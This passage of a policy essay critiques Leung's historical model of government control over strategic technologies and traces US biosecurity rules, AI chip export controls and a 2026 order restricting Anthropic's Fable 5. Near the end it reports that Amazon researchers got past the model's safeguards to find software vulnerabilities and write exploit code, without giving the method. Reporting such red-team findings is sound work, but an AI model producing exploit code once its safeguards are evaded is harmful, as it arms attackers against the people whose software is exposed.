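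Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and some withdrew their earlier warnings, saying they had overstated the risks. Delay helped the scientists, because by 1978 NIH had concluded that its original guidelines were unnecessarily strict. It relaxed them that December, which made it much harder to argue that Congress urgently needed to extend them.

Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, and many submitted their plans to NIH for approval. They plausibly did so because compliance weakened the case for a law, and because a company that ignored the accepted standard would have looked terrible after an accident. In Cambridge, the ordinance also bound them, whoever funded the research. Compliance became easier each time NIH relaxed the rules, so the companies' record is weak evidence of whether they would have obeyed more demanding voluntary rules.

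### Patents shift power towards firms

Investors had put about $600 million into small genetic engineering companies by 1980. That year the government made such investments more attractive in two ways.

The first was the Supreme Court's ruling in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*. Ananda Chakrabarty had engineered a bacterium that could break down crude oil, and the patent office had refused him a patent because it was alive. The court ruled that he could have one. Companies could now expect to own the organisms they engineered, just as a manufacturer could own the design of a machine.

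The second was the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities and small businesses patent discoveries they had made with federal money. A university could patent a professor's NIH-funded discovery and sell a company the right to develop it. The government kept a licence to use these inventions, but it largely gave up the chance to control them through ownership because it wanted them to become products.

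The number of biotechnology patents granted each year rose from 1,831 in 1982 to 4,864 in 1993. Universities and companies also became harder to tell apart. In the late 1980s, 31% of the biology faculty at MIT had ties to industry.

Leung says that private funders spent half as much as the federal government on basic research before the 1980s and three times as much afterwards. The second figure can't be right for basic research as a whole, because the 2017 article she cites for it reports that the government's share had only just fallen below half. Firms gained a great deal of power after 1980 but kept relying on publicly funded science.

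The government could still use its research money to keep knowledge from becoming private property. In the late 1990s a company called Celera set out to sequence the human genome, sell access to the data and patent some of the genes. The publicly funded Human Genome Project was already sequencing the genome and releasing its data free. Both groups announced drafts in June 2000. In 2013 the Supreme Court narrowed gene patents too. It ruled against Myriad Genetics, which had controlled testing for two genes linked to breast cancer, and held that nobody could patent naturally occurring DNA.

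The government regulated biotechnology products much more strictly than research. A company using its own money could engineer a microbe with little federal supervision, but it needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a drug made with it. Other agencies regulated engineered crops and releases into the environment. On the control ladder, products were subject to licensing, while most privately funded research was uncontrolled.

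### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and injuring seventeen. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. Congress responded to the attacks with laws that covered civilian laboratories as well as military ones.

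A 1996 law created the Select Agent Program to regulate shipments of certain dangerous microbes and toxins. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who could possess them, and a 2002 law required laboratories that held them to register. These rules apply to companies and universities that possess a listed agent, whether or not they receive grants. They are the closest the US has come to licensing biological research in general, but they cover only listed agents.

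Foreign researchers also faced new restrictions. In the first half of 2003, the government's refusal to admit some of them disrupted at least 24 biodefence projects at 20 universities. Foreign students' applications to American graduate programmes in the life sciences fell by 24% between 2003 and 2004, at least partly because of the tighter rules. Forty scientific and educational organisations protested jointly in 2005.

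The government had much less success controlling publication. It created an advisory board on biosecurity in 2005, but the board could only make recommendations. When officials sought changes to a paper on the 1918 influenza virus that year, the editor of *Science* replied that the government could not stop publication unless the paper was classified. In 2011 the board advised against publishing the full details of two experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Scientists objected, and in March 2012 the board approved revised versions of both papers.

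The government also gained little power over biotechnology companies by becoming their customer, less than it had over rocket makers. Federal biodefence spending rose from $685 million in 2001 to over $8 billion in 2009, but private firms received only $137 million in biodefence grants and contracts between 1995 and 2005. Later programmes paid firms far more to develop vaccines and treatments for the national stockpile, but many still avoided the work because they expected better returns from ordinary medicine. Leung cites average returns in 2001 of about 32% for successful biotechnology companies and 8.5% for major defence contractors. This comparison is rather unfair because it leaves out the many biotechnology companies that failed, but investors were hoping to back the successful ones.

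### Control through grants

After the bird flu dispute, the government went back to grant conditions. A 2012 policy required federally funded institutions to review certain experiments on fifteen agents and toxins. In 2014 the government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. NIH lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

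Private research remained a gap in US oversight. In 2017 the company Tonix announced that it had paid for the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, as part of its work on a vaccine. The US review policy did not apply, because the money was private and horsepox was not on the policy's list. The laboratory was in Canada, so even a US law covering private research at home might not have stopped the experiment.

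A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. President Trump ordered its replacement the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for a new policy within 120 days. It also called for a strategy for research conducted without federal funding, and for proposed legislation wherever the government lacked the power to carry out that strategy.

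The new policy arrived more than ten months late, in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, though NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents it as the first explicit prohibition on the research itself. A footnote in the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), acknowledges that stopping those without federal funding would take a new statute. Such institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight and warned that not doing so may affect their chances of federal funding later.

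Grant conditions can still cover some privately funded research. Any institution that receives federal life-sciences funding must now check all of its life-sciences research against the policy, whoever funds it, and report privately funded dangerous work to its main federal funder each year. An institution that violates the policy can lose its existing grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* warns that false certifications may also lead to liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A university with hundreds of grants therefore has much more to lose than a start-up funded entirely by investors.

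The policy also replaces the old list of agents with a general test of risk, so it could now cover an unlisted virus like horsepox. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease specialists argue that the ban goes too far and could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, although the policy permits development of essential vaccines and treatments.

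The same problem arises with synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from companies that manufacture the sequences they request. Many suppliers voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences and investigate suspicious customers. On November 5, 2026, the US government announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from approved suppliers that do both. The requirement will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to the journalist Wang Fang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told *Science* that he hoped the requirement would lead suppliers to screen all their customers, including those without federal funding.

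Some suppliers want the government to go further. Jason Gammack, who runs one, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips screening can win orders from one that pays for it. In the 1970s, by contrast, voluntary compliance helped companies avoid a law. Suppliers' support for regulation also fits poorly with Leung's model, in which firms resist limits on whom they can sell to. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cites industry support as one reason for the policy's political momentum, but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

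A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene-synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Unlike the November policy, it would not depend on who funds the customer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, was still urging Congress to close that gap after the November announcement, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

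## What do the four histories show together, and how far can they support a forecast?

The US government tried to control all four technologies, but it went much further with some than with others, and not all of its controls lasted. In the table below, a control "held" if American firms and researchers still had to obey it, even if the technology had spread to other countries.

| Technology | Origin | Trigger of intervention | Main instruments | Highest rung reached | Did control hold? |
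|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Defence-first, with public money | The atomic bomb | The 1946 monopoly, then licences and secrecy | Full monopoly | Largely; firms gained reactors, fuel and finally enrichment, but under licence |
| Aerospace | Defence-first, with some private satellite research | Fear of an AT&T monopoly (1960–62); missile know-how reaching China (1998) | Purchases, licences, export controls | A monopoly on civilian launches, ended in 1986 | Largely; export rules loosened after 2013, and SpaceX needs the government less than older firms did |
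| Cryptography | Defence-first at the NSA, then rediscovered at Stanford | Open research from 1976, then commercial encryption | Standards, secrecy orders, export controls | Export and secrecy rules | No; the main export limits ended in 2000 |
| Biotechnology | Civilian-first | Scientists' own safety worries (1974); the anthrax letters (2001) | Grant conditions, registration of dangerous microbes | Licensing, for products and listed microbes | Partly; most privately funded research stayed outside |

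Controls lasted best where firms or researchers needed something from the government. Nuclear companies needed fuel and licences, rocket makers needed contracts, and universities needed grants. Encryption companies needed little except permission to export, and their foreign competitors were already selling similar products.

The US government imposed its strongest control early, when Congress created the nuclear monopoly in 1946 and there was hardly any private industry to take over. It did not seize an established private industry in any of the four fields. It came closest in aerospace, where it stopped AT&T from owning the satellite business that AT&T had opened up, and later gave NASA a monopoly on civilian launches. This is relevant to AI because large private AI companies already exist. But the American pattern does not hold everywhere, since Britain nationalised its main aircraft makers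 in 1977.

Governments also tended to impose restrictions faster than they lifted them. Congress tightened the satellite export rules within months of the 1998 press reports about China and took more than fourteen years to let the president loosen them. The government kept its enrichment business for over half a century. The clearest exception is the recombinant DNA guidelines, which NIH relaxed after two and a half years.

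Two other episodes do not fit the general pattern well. Gas centrifuge designs were easy to copy, yet secrecy kept American companies from developing the machines on their own terms, probably because the few firms able to build them also wanted government work. Fear alone did not lead to general control of biotechnology, even after the anthrax letters.

### How Leung's model scored

Leung tested her model on three of these technologies. The model predicts whether each goal, resource and constraint will grow, shrink or stay the same as the technology matures. For each technology, she recorded what happened to each item or marked it as irrelevant, and she did the same for the seven relationships between the actors.

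She concludes that the model performs well but doesn't give it an overall score. Counting the cells in her tables gives 37 matches out of 51 for the actors and 16 out of 21 for the relationships, or about 74% altogether.

| Part of the model | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 15 of 21 |
| Firms | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 15 |
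| Researchers | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| **All actors** | **10 of 17** | **12 of 17** | **15 of 17** | **37 of 51** |
| **Relationships** | **4 of 7** | **6 of 7** | **6 of 7** | **16 of 21** |

The score for the actors makes the model look better than it is, because three of the seventeen rows were almost certain to hold: that firms would keep maximising profit, that researchers would keep pursuing research, and that researchers would keep needing outside funding. Without those rows, the score falls to 28 out of 42.

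Four other rows all describe private money overtaking public money. The state's research funding becomes less important and firms' funding becomes more important, while the state does less to support researchers and firms do more. The model gets all twelve of these cells right, but because the rows describe the same change, that is closer to one successful prediction than to four.

A simple guess that all seven relationships would get stronger would have done nearly as well as Leung's model, scoring 13 out of 21 compared with 16. The model's whole advantage comes from predicting that one relationship, the state's support for research, would weaken.

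The model did worst on two of its more distinctive predictions, that firms would face public backlash for selling to the state and that researchers would clash with firms over ethics. The first happened only in cryptography and the second only in biotechnology, where the argument was mainly about patents and openness. Leung accepts that the evidence for both is weak and says the model should reflect this. Both predictions bear on her forecasts about AI firms and researchers.

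Leung did the scoring herself, and she could easily have scored some cells differently. In her text, she writes that tighter legislation was a consistent trend in all three cases, and she cites the satellite export law as the aerospace example. In her table, she marks legislation in aerospace as unchanged because aviation was already heavily regulated. Following the text instead of the table would raise the score for the actors from 37 to 40. Her model may therefore fit the history slightly better than her tables suggest, but the score is only a rough guide because it depends on such choices.

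A good score also doesn't mean that the state got what it wanted. The model fits cryptography best, matching 21 of 24 cells, and aerospace worst, matching 14. Yet the government lost most of its control over cryptography and kept a great deal of influence over aerospace. In Leung's view, encryption firms appear to have won, both on exports and on compulsory access to decrypted data.

### Three explanations for the misses

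The model missed 19 cells. Leung attributes 14 to three factors the model omitted and gives separate explanations for the other five, such as the small number of cryptography researchers.

A state that starts a technology as a defence project cares about military strength and security from the beginning. With a civilian-first technology such as biotechnology, it focuses on economic growth first and security later. This explains why the state's military and safety goals in biotechnology grew over time, although the model predicted they would stay constant. Leung wonders whether defence-first technologies also bring more conflict over exports, but says she lacks the evidence to test this.

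**The state as customer.** Aerospace firms relied on government contracts, which strengthened the state and made protest less effective. This is the most convincing of the three explanations because Leung describes how it worked. But aerospace is her only case with a dominant government customer, so anything else peculiar to the industry would fit the results equally well.

Differences among firms could plausibly explain why only some faced a backlash. Apple and Google had to worry about public opinion more than little-known suppliers did, and biodefence companies escaped criticism partly because few people had heard of them. But this explanation supports only a prediction that some firms will face a backlash, which is much harder to get wrong than a prediction that firms in general will.

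Leung added these explanations after seeing where the model had failed, and she doesn't always apply them consistently. In her tables she attributes the lack of a backlash against aerospace firms to the industry's defence origins, but in her text she attributes it mainly to the state's role as a customer. Defence origins are the weaker explanation, because she also classes cryptography, the one case where a backlash occurred, as defence-first. With only three cases, she could make three extra explanations fit almost any set of results.

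It isn't clear which kind of origin AI had. Leung says the state sought economic growth first and military strength later in AI, as it did in biotechnology. She says military value became central only in 2014, with a Pentagon strategy for keeping its lead through autonomous technology. But she also reports that DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. In 1983 it announced a $1 billion, ten-year programme whose planned uses included a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy.

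Leung also scored AI's history up to 2019. Her arrows match the theory on 15 of the 17 items about actors, but some arrows seem to record what she expected to happen rather than what had happened. For example, she marks the innovation capacity of AI researchers as declining, although she writes that it was still a valuable resource and "may" become less so. The match is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it appears.

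### When should the conflict over AI have begun?

Leung doesn't predict when AI will enter "consolidation and contestation", the last and most conflict-ridden of her three phases, but her dates for the earlier technologies allow a rough forecast. The calculation below starts from 2013, when she thinks AI's commercial phase began, and adds the number of years between the start of commercialisation and the start of contestation for the earlier technologies.

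| Technology | Commercialisation began | Contestation began | Gap | Equivalent year for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1992 | 2001 | 9 years | 2022 |
| Cryptography | 1981 | 1991 | 10 years | 2023 |
| Biotechnology | 1980 | 2001 | 21 years | 2034 |

Leung did not make this calculation and isn't to blame for its result. A forecast that conflict will increase "between 2022 and 2034" would be very hard to get wrong, since it allows twelve years for something many people would have expected anyway.

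Two of the three contestation dates also fall in 2001. In biotechnology, that is the year of the anthrax letters, which had little to do with how mature the industry was. If the letters had arrived in 1991, the gap would have been 11 years instead of 21. In aerospace, 2001 seems late, because Congress had already put satellites back on the munitions list in the fight over exports to China. Dating the conflict from March 1999, when that change took effect, would shorten the gap to seven years and move the earliest date for AI to 2020.

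The starting date for AI is just as uncertain. Leung describes an earlier commercial boom in expert systems, programs that answered questions in a specialised field by following rules. Their sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to $2 billion in 1988, before the market collapsed. If AI's commercial phase had begun in 1980, the same three gaps would have put the start of serious conflict between 1989 and 2001. There are good reasons to start from 2013 instead, but they are much easier to see in hindsight, because the later boom lasted.

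Leung's account also implies that the timing will be difficult to predict. She describes firms and the state settling into an uneasy balance that lasts until outside pressure, such as growing rivalry with another country or public alarm, upsets it. A model of how technologies mature can't predict when an event like the mailing of anthrax to a senator will occur.

### What can three American cases prove?

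None of Leung's three technologies as a whole ended up under government ownership, but three cases are too few to rule out even a fairly high chance of a takeover. If the government took over half of all such technologies in the long run, a sample of three would still include no takeovers one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½).

The estimate also depends heavily on whether a researcher thinks nuclear technology belongs in the comparison. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for very small samples, estimates the chance of an event by adding one to the number of times it has happened, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first by the second. For no takeovers in three cases, it gives (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20%. Including nuclear technology makes it one monopoly in four cases and raises the estimate to (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 33%. Neither figure is a serious forecast for AI, since the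 rule treats the cases as a random and independent sample.

When Leung left out nuclear technology, the one state monopoly, she also left out the case that fits her life cycle model worst. In her model, the state uses its legal powers more as a technology matures. With nuclear technology, Congress started with almost complete control and later gave parts of it back.

The 1946 law also dates from a period, 1944 to 1951, when leaders were unusually open to radical proposals, according to a study that Hatz cites. A comparison that omits those years will tend to make gradual change look like the only possibility.

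Leung's three cases are not independent either. Satellites and encryption were both on the munitions list, and the Clinton administration moved commercial versions of both to the Commerce Department in 1996. Similarities between the two histories may therefore reflect the politics of the 1990s rather than anything strategic technologies have in common. Adding British aerospace would have helped with this problem and brought a takeover into the sample.

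Part of the finding is also true by definition. Leung studies technologies of central political interest to states, and writes that a technology's importance to security "guarantees the involvement of the state", so it is no surprise that the state got involved in all three cases. Her evidence that conflict over exports grew in each case is more informative, because the conflict might not have grown.

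The four histories suggest two plausible explanations for why control lasted in some fields. Officials may succeed when a technology needs large, expensive equipment that they can find and inspect, or when its developers depend on the government. Both were true of nuclear technology and the older aerospace industry, and neither was true of commercial encryption. University biotechnology often needed only modest equipment but depended on federal grants, and the conditions the government attached to those grants were fairly effective. The biotechnology case therefore slightly favours dependence as the more important cause.

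Frontier AI has the opposite combination. Training the best models requires enormous data centres, but the companies get most of their money from private investors and customers. In 2019, Leung already described the US government as a minor funder of AI research. The government should find frontier AI fairly easy to control if expensive equipment matters most, but much harder if companies' dependence on government money matters more. The nearest precedent is SpaceX, which also has expensive equipment and mostly private revenue, but its history is too recent to settle the question.

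### Leung's own caveats

Leung anticipated some of these criticisms. She calls her predictions "conservative by design", meaning that they extend past trends and leave out exceptional events. She wanted to correct a habit of treating AI as entirely new. She thought history made it doubtful that AI companies had become too big to regulate, as some commentators said in 2019, or that their employees had become a powerful political force, as others thought.

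This is a good defence of using the past as a starting point. Someone who knew nothing else about AI would do better to expect familiar conflicts than to invent a new kind of politics for it. But a method that leaves out exceptional events can't show that they are unlikely. Her model doesn't address ownership, so it gives no assurance that the government will stop short of taking over AI companies.

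She also names three ways in which AI could be an exception:

- AI companies might become more powerful than any earlier firms, because a single company could gain vast wealth from a sufficiently advanced system.
- Tension between the US and China might become so severe that the government organises the industry much more effectively than she predicts, and places far tighter limits on companies.
- AI researchers might form an unusually international community with a shared sense of mission, and gain influence when she expects them to lose it.

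These possibilities are sensible, but they point in different directions. Very rich companies might resist the state, while a crisis with China might greatly strengthen it. Leung doesn't say how likely she thinks each one is. If one happens, the model's prediction should be counted as wrong in that respect, even though she warned that it might be.

She also notes that the model leaves out campaign groups and other parts of civil society, and doesn't connect domestic politics to negotiations between countries. She adds that it makes the pattern look inevitable, when people might be able to avoid some of the more damaging conflicts by acting at the right moment. If governments or companies learn from the earlier cases, AI's history may differ from them.

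### Does every powerful technology come under government authority?

Grogan (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from history than Leung did. In the abstract of *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan claims that AI is coming under government authority "like every dual-use technology that has altered the calculus of state power". Grogan argues that this follows from the nature of the technology, so nobody needs to plan it. Grogan wrote the paper shortly after the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 and excluded it from government contracts.

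Cryptography is a clear counterexample to the claim that states gain control of every strategic technology. It mattered so much to state power that the NSA tried unsuccessfully for more than twenty years to restrict its use.

Governments still regulate encryption, through export reviews in the US and removal orders in Britain. But if rules like these are enough to put a technology under government authority, then cars and medicines are under it too, and the claim isn't specific to strategic technologies.

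Grogan could also argue that encryption never really changed the balance of power, since the NSA found other ways to read many of the messages it wanted. But that would make the claim circular. If a technology counts as important only when the government takes control of it, no history could prove the claim wrong.

Grogan's own account of the AI market makes government control look harder. The paper argues that freely available models have caught up with the leading commercial ones, that many of the best come from China, and that a wide range of governments and private groups can afford to build them. If so, AI now has the cheap copies and capable foreign suppliers that defeated the controls on encryption.

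Grogan also expects AI to split permanently into a commercial branch and a classified one for national security. Cryptography seemed split this way in the 1970s, when the NSA knew things that outside researchers hadn't yet discovered. But the separation didn't last. By 2003 the agency had approved a public cipher for protecting classified information.

Grogan argues that openly published models can increase a government's control. A government that has its own copy of a model's weights can keep using the model if the supplier goes bankrupt, changes its terms or withdraws access. This is particularly useful to a government that has just fallen out with a supplier. But the government controls only its own use of the model, because everyone else can download the same weights.

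## Has the US government used export controls and other laws to constrain AI firms?

Leung predicted in 2019 that the US government would use "tools such as export controls" to constrain AI firms and researchers. She expected the controls to have limited success, particularly with software, because the encryption rules had failed. She also expected strong resistance from AI firms and scientists.

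The government has repeatedly used export controls on AI since then, as Leung predicted. Until June 2026, however, almost all the controls it enforced applied to chips, so they constrained chipmakers far more than the companies that train AI models. The government also began letting chipmakers sell some controlled chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, which no one would expect from her model.

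The chip rules rely on a score called total processing performance (TPP). It is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 and H200, which companies use to train and run AI models, each score about 16,000.

| Date | Step | Main threshold or condition | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips for China | TPP of 4,800, plus data links of 600 gigabytes a second | Tightened a year later |
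| October 2023 | Wider chip controls | No test of data links | Still the basis of the chip rules |
| January 2025 | First control on trained model files | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Never enforced; repealed in November 2026 |
| August 2025 | H20 chips for China | 15% of revenue to the government | Overtaken by the H200 decision |
| January 2026 | H200 chips for China | Case-by-case review, a volume cap and 25% of revenue | 879,000 chips approved by May, few of them delivered |
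| June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic | A licence for any foreign person's access to two models | Lifted after 18 days |
| November 2026 | Control on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s | In force since November 19 |

### Why the controls fell on hardware

Controls on AI software looked likely when Leung was writing. In November 2018 the Commerce Department had asked for comments on restricting exports of several emerging technologies, including neural networks, computer vision and AI chips. Leung saw this as a first step towards the controls she predicted.

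Companies objected at once. In the news article *Curbs on A.I. Exports?*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, said that governments could adequately control very few such exports and might do real damage if they made a mistake. Ezell and Foote (2019) warned in *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* that too broad a definition would cause American companies to lose exports and jobs.

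The department did not follow its notice with matching controls. Abdelhady suggests in *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that officials may have found emerging technologies hard to define, or that the Trump administration kept changing its mind about China.

*Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, August 2019) explains why software was a bad target for export controls. According to the article, a control works best when the country imposing it has a large enough share of the market for its refusal to sell to matter. It also helps if the product is large and has to leave through a port, which is not true of algorithms and was not true of encryption software.

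The article named one notable exception, the equipment and expertise for designing and making AI chips, where the US and a few other democracies still had an edge. Six months later CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concluded in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* that controls on chip-making equipment were likely to be highly effective. Leung's thesis does not include this exception in its prediction, so the article's forecast was better.

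In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most export controls on civilian goods, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, equipment for making them and supercomputer parts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarises the rules.

The chip rule applied only to chips that met both its tests, for processing power and for data-link speed, so Nvidia slowed the data links on its best chips and kept selling them in China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the data-link test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as limiting China's access to technology that would modernise its armed forces. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits. Hardware is easier to control than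 software, but Nvidia could still redesign its chips faster than officials could rewrite the rule.

### The model-file rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend export controls to trained models. Its rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain. Running at full speed, which no real cluster sustains, 10,000 H100 chips would need almost four months to perform that many operations. The rule also gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, allowed countries under arms embargoes almost no access, and set caps for all other countries.

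The rule did not restrict openly published weights. Its drafters concentrated on weights that a few companies were already trying to protect, and so did not attempt the kind of control that had failed with encryption.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so a control on model weights stayed in the regulations for almost two years without constraining anybody. This case therefore doesn't test Leung's forecast that such controls would work badly.

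### Chips for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 in China. That August it agreed to allow the sales if Nvidia paid it 15% of the revenue, and it offered AMD the same terms for a similar chip. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25% share. The H200's performance is more than three times the limit the government set in 2022.

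On January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the rules for licensing exports of certain advanced computing chips. Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences, but now they would consider each application on its merits. Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the US, and the buyer must stop banned parties from using the chips remotely.

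On November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export control law to publish companies' applications for licences to send AI chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Between December and May, companies applied to send 3.4 million chips, and officials approved 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, and that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military.

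Far fewer chips reached China than the government had approved. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reported that some approved orders were still marked "not shipped" when the data came out. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. The government had not yet received most of the money for which it had relaxed a security control.

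The payments also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*, citing New York Times reporting, says that the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building and that its owners had ties to a private equity firm under US trade restrictions. None of this proves that the payments affected any particular decision.

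The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written a rule extending its restrictions on listed firms to their affiliates, but suspended it for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule might not have stopped New Matrix, because its coverage depended on how much of a company the listed firm owned.

Leung expected the government to weigh security against the economic cost of controls. Her model allows for looser rules, such as the satellite waivers of the 1990s, but in it a licence is a way to stop or permit a sale. Here the government used the licence to make money. This also raises a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a payment in return for an export licence looks a lot like one.

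The government tightened the rules again in November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them in another country. The new rule requires a licence to send covered chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Because BIS thinks chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere, the rule also requires licences for shipments to those countries, with an exception for some American companies.

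Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes this as much closer scrutiny of third-party data centres. It is hard to reconcile with the H200 licences, because a data centre in Malaysia may now need permission to rent 751 chips to Tencent, even though the same department had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to the company. One explanation is that different officials were in charge. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule.

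### Why Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Anthropic switched off both models in response to the Commerce Department's order of June 12 because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but it did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

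The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, disagree about how serious this was. Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but others can check this claim.

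If Anthropic is right, the order did not keep the ability from China at all. It did show that the government can make a company withdraw a hosted model within hours, which is much faster and better enforcement than Leung expected for software. The control may still have achieved nothing, which would fit Leung's forecast.

The order's legal basis was weak. Officials used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

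It is not clear that answering a foreigner's question is an export. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but the user of a hosted model never sees them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, although a rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

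The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. This is a real concern that Anthropic itself has raised. But the export rules don't treat running a program as receiving its source code merely because a skilled engineer could reconstruct some of it. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in the rules too, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

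The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the US used blunt tools because it had no trusted process for assessing such a risk.

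Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work, so the order didn't prompt all of it. Still, although the executive order of June 2 had made early access voluntary, the Commerce Department showed ten days later what could happen to a company that clashed with it.

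Other developers probably noticed the restrictions on Anthropic's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. By late 2026 the US had no standing export rule for AI models, but it could restrict a model by sending a letter, and companies had good reason to agree to limits before receiving one.

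### Have the chip controls worked?

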